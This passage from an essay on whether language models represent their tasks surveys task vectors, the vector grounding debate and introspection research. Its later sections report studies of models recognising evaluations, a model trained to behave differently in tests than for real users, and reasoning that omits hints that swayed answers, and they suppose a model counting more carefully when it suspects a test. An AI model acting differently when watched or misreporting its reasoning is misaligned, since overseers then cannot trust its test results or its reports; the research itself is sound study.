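2. Record the network's activity at the last arrow, in one of its middle layers. This list of numbers is the task vector.
3. Start again with a prompt that contains no examples, only "Peru →".
4. Replace the activity at the arrow in the same layer with the recorded numbers, and let the network finish.
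5. See whether it answers "Lima".

Because the query is about Kenya, the recorded activity cannot already contain the answer for Peru. The researchers tried 18 tasks, including translation, changing the tense of verbs and finding the next letter of the alphabet, on models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. Given a vector instead of examples, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

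Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task while inserting the vector for another, and the model mostly performed the second task. When they converted each vector into the words it made most likely, the words for the capitals task included "capital" and "cities".

Todd, Li and colleagues independently found something similar in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They looked for the parts of the network that carry information about the task, concentrating on attention heads, which move information from one word of the text to another. They first shuffled the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo, and the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output from correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads,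 they added together the average outputs of the ten heads that helped most, and called the sum a function vector.

Adding this vector to GPT-J's activity raised its accuracy from 39 to 91 per cent when the prompt contained shuffled examples, and from about 6 to 58 per cent when it contained none. In the largest version of Llama 2, accuracy without examples rose from 8 to 84 per cent. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites, a model could continue "The word 'fast' means" with "slow", although the sentence contains no instruction to give an opposite.

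A sceptic could say that the vector is only a switch. A knob on a washing machine also selects a task, whatever clothes are inside, but we would not say that its position gives the machine any information about washing. The comparison is partly fair, but nobody designed the vectors or assigned them to tasks. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add and subtract vectors to get a new task, such as taking the last country in a list and giving its capital, which suggests that the vectors have some internal structure. They also built substitute vectors that favoured the same words as the originals, but these worked less well, so the original vectors contain more than a list of likely answers.

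Later work has made the picture more complicated:

- Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models and found that removing the heads that form function vectors did more damage than removing those that copy earlier patterns in the text. The difference was greatest in larger models.
- *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) reports that a vector taken from written examples can make a model perform the same task on pictures.
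- Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that a single vector fails on some tasks that combine a mapping with its reverse, as in translating between two languages in both directions.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extracted function vectors from instructions as well as from examples. Both kinds worked, but they came from largely different attention heads, and using both together worked better than using either alone. So the models have no single internal label for "give the opposite" that an instruction and a set of examples both activate. A person who was shown a task and then told what it was would normally recognise it as the same one.

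Even so, this is a better example of a machine representing its task than any of the simpler machines. The museum's counter has no cell that distinguishes visitors from bottles. A language model that is finding capitals is in a different state from one that is translating, and when researchers move that state into a new context, the model finds capitals there too. However, most of the tasks in these experiments need an answer of only about one word, and the vector indicates which answer to give but not why anybody wants it.

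### The vector grounding problem

Whether such states mean anything to the model is a version of Harnad's question. He asked it about arbitrary symbols, whereas a modern network computes with vectors, which can be more or less similar to each other. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that using vectors instead of symbols does not solve the problem. Two vectors can be close together because their words occur in similar sentences, but this by itself does not connect either word to the world.

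Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call grounding. Four are links from a word to perception and action, to other words, to an understanding shared by speaker and listener, or to a store of facts. They think the fifth is the central issue, which is whether an internal state refers to a thing in the world. Their answer uses the ideas about function that applied to the counter and the frog. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing through a causal chain and the system's history gave it the function of doing so.

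The causal chain is easy to find. Paris affected the people who wrote about it, and their writing affected the network. The function is harder to establish, because basic training only rewards predicting text. If people often wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a good predictor would sometimes write it too. But developers usually train models further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters who know the facts prefer "Canberra", however common the mistake is. Training then preserves a state that tracks Australia's actual capital partly because the state is accurate. Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state can refer to the world, and that a model needs neither a body nor images for this.

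One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so their ratings might give the state only the function of tracking what raters will accept, rather than that of tracking Australia. What raters will accept matches the facts whenever the raters are right, just as flies and small dark moving things usually go together in a pond. A defender can reply that raters want the truth and check their answers, so the facts explain most of the ratings. This seems reasonable for capital cities but less so for questions raters know little about.

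### Harnad's reply

Harnad disagrees in *Vector Grounding?*, his comment on Mollo and Millière's abstract, saying that the words language models use "are not grounded for them, just for us". He argues that computing with vectors still means manipulating symbols according to their shape, because the symbols of vector algebra are as arbitrary as any others. A word such as "apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise apples and do things with them.

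He accepts that most words do not need to be grounded directly. His group's work on the structure of dictionaries suggested that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the rest. His correspondent had compared language models with blind people, who learn a lot about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replies that blind people understand these descriptions because they have grounded many other words in their own touch, hearing and movement. A model that has only text has no directly grounded words with which to define the others.

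"Red" is a good example of a word that belongs in such a set. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) says that he asks his students what "red" means, and they are always stumped, although they can all pick out red things. Small children learn the word without knowing about wavelengths. If the meaning of "red" consists in the ability to pick out red things, no amount of text can supply it.

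The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harnad requires an ability to recognise things, while Mollo and Millière require a relation of reference, which someone can have without that ability. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. Harnad can answer that Putnam had seen plenty of trees. Harnad's argument is therefore strong against the claim that a text-only model understands words as people do. It is weaker support for the claim that the model's words refer to things only in the minds of its users, because Harnad does not explain why a selected causal connection through other people could never be enough.

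### Borrowing meaning from human text

Lyre attributed only functional grounding to AlphaGo, but in *"Understanding AI"* (2024) he finds all three kinds of grounding in language models to some degree. Their functional grounding is strong because their words have detailed relations to other words. They have indirect causal grounding because the people who wrote their training text interacted with the things it describes. They have some social grounding because they learn from a community's language and take part in conversations in it. Lyre concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense.

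Some experimental evidence suggests that text carries information about things it cannot show. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, studied models trained only on text. They gave each model a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, then tested it on other colours. They did the same with words such as "left" and "north", paired with positions in a grid. The largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the pattern to words not in the examples.

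GPT-3's training data might have included the standard codes, since they are common on web pages. The researchers therefore rotated the whole space of colours or positions, which changed every code but kept the relations between them, and the model could still often find the pattern. When they reassigned the codes at random, it did much worse. The model had apparently learned something from text about how colours are arranged, so that a few known codes were enough to place the other colours.

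This weakens the comparison with a learner who has only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, and partly answers Bender and Koller's doubts about what their octopus could learn about coconuts. But Harnad would point out that a colour code is another string of symbols. The model can place "crimson" near "scarlet" and give a code for it, but it still cannot pick a red apple out of a bowl.

### Images, tools and robots

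Most leading models now accept images, so they can pick out the red apple in a photograph, which is part of what Harnad asks for. But a model that accepts images does not always rely on them, as *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed. The study used altered pictures, such as familiar animals with an extra leg and a three-stripe logo with a fourth stripe added. Leading models of the time counted perfectly in the original pictures but were right only about 17 per cent of the time, on average, in the altered ones. They usually gave the number that would have been correct for the original, which suggests that they were answering from general knowledge of the subject rather than from the picture.

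Tools let a model check its statements. Kolasani and colleagues' models could use a tool to get the current board, and a model at a bottling plant could use one to read the number in the register. The answer comes from the actual register and can show that the model was wrong. This matters more than the fact that the answer arrives as text, because a word that leads to a check on the world has a use that a word in a dictionary does not have. It will still not persuade someone who thinks that text can never ground anything.

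Some general-purpose models also control robots. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, treats the movements of a robot arm as if they were words, so one network can learn from web pages, photographs and recordings of robots. In about 6,000 trials, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32 per cent for the previous system. When it had to choose an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock. It had learned what hammers are for largely from the web, and it applied this to an object on a table.

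In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad allows that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided it could recognise and handle what its words refer to on something like a human scale. RT-2 is far from that. Nunes and Antunes's definition of grounding would also require the agent's own goals to determine which experiences are relevant, but RT-2 gets its goals from whoever types the instruction.

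### Recognising a test

A model can understand an instruction without knowing what its answer is for. The same question about chess could come from a student, a company choosing a model to buy, or a researcher who will never read the answer. Several groups have tested whether models can tell how their answers will be used.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Their score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a longer task. Models were also much better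 than chance at identifying what a test was meant to measure.

These models judged transcripts when asked, which is different from considering during a task whether it is real. They may also have recognised tests by their style, such as neat multiple-choice questions, so a test that closely copied real conversations might fool them. Recognising tests by style would still be a kind of knowledge, since people often recognise exam questions that way too.

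Some models mention, without being asked, that they may be undergoing a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated safety audit. When the company's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with artificial scenarios, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. This suggests that the activity had been affecting its behaviour, and that its remarks about tests were more than a phrase it had picked up.

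In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues deliberately created a clearer case. They trained a model to write computer code in one style during evaluations and in another for real users. They then took a direction in the original model's activity that separated tests from real use, and pushed the trained model's activity towards real use. The trained model switched to the style for real users even when the prompt contained strong signs of a test. It therefore had a state for "this is a test" that controlled its behaviour and could be wrong. Unlike the counter's miscounting of a sleeve, such an error concerns the situation the model is working in rather than the objects it is working on.

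### Describing behaviour acquired in training

A model that says it is playing chess could be repeating what the user told it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could describe its own behaviour without having been told about it. They trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which it always took the riskier option, such as a gamble on a large sum over a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples never described this behaviour or used words such as "risk". When asked about its attitude to risk, the model chose words such as "bold" and gave itself a high score for taking risks, while a model trained on the safer options described itself as cautious.

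A simple explanation is that the training made risk-related words more likely in every context. To test this, the researchers trained models to behave differently under different names, and found that the models could describe each character's policy without mixing them up. Models that took risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase were more likely than other models to agree that their behaviour depended on some odd feature of the prompt, but they generally could not say what the trigger was.

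Binder, Chua and colleagues asked in *Looking Inward* (2024) whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, for example whether its answer would be an even number. They also trained GPT-4o on records of Llama's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama was correct 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

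In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage. They asked 21 models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely similar models. The two studies used different tasks, and only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that self-knowledge in these models is narrow and depends on training.

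### Reports about internal states

Unlike a calculator, Claude 3.5 Haiku can describe how it adds, but its description is wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

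The model identified its task correctly but misdescribed its method. People make similar mistakes, and few can describe how they recognise a face. The error is therefore no reason to deny that the model knew it was adding. But it shows that a fluent account of a process can come from human text rather than from the process. The reasoning that models write out before they answer has the same weakness. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

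To find out whether a report depends on the state it describes, one can change the state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. Find the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. Add this pattern to the model's activity while it is dealing with something unrelated.
3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

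At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the model could not have worked out the answer by reading it. However, the model could easily have invented its other remarks about the experience, such as how the thought felt.

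In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its answers seem to have depended on something like a record of what it had been about to say, and not only on the text. But the experiment also shows that someone can easily falsify that record.

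### Telling a model to count bottles

Suppose the bottling plant replaces its counter with a general-purpose model that receives pictures from a camera above the belt. The manager writes: "Count the bottles that pass, so that the packing department can put 24 in each crate." The model can generate a paraphrase of this instruction, an explanation that a short crate would annoy customers, and a question about whether to include broken bottles. If the manager later moves the camera to the museum and tells the model to count visitors, it will treat the old total as no longer applicable, which the register could not do.

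The model probably also has an internal state that helps make it count rather than, say, describe the labels. If experiments with simple tasks are a guide, researchers might be able to copy this state to make the model count something else. The model's word "bottle" refers to bottles at least through human text and the camera, though Harnad would also want the model to physically handle some bottles. By these standards, the model knows much more about its task than the old counter did.

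The model could still count less accurately than the old register, which had no information about crates that could bias its count. If every crate described in the model's training data holds 24 bottles, it may report 24 for a crate that holds 23, as models did with the extra legs. It might then report that it counted the bottles one at a time, and believe this in whatever sense it believes anything.

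The model may also be unable to tell whether there are any bottles, because identical pictures could come from the belt, from a recording or from a simulation that engineers use to compare models. A person counting bottles on a screen at home would be in the same position. We would still say that this person knew the task was to count bottles, even if they might not know whether anyone uses the count to fill crates.

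The watchman can drive to the plant and look, but the model can check only if people give it a way to, such as briefly stopping the belt or comparing its total with the warehouse's records. Even then, engineers could simulate the warehouse too. A model that suspected a test might also count more carefully than usual, so a good score would not show how well it counts on an ordinary night shift.

If the model detected that the bottles were simulated, it would probably report this and continue counting if the engineers asked it to. The watchman, by contrast, would want to know why nobody had told him that his screen had shown a recording for a month. Whether anything in the model would have a purpose of its own after the discovery depends on the same disputed questions that arose over the CoinRun agent, about training, reward and having something at stake.
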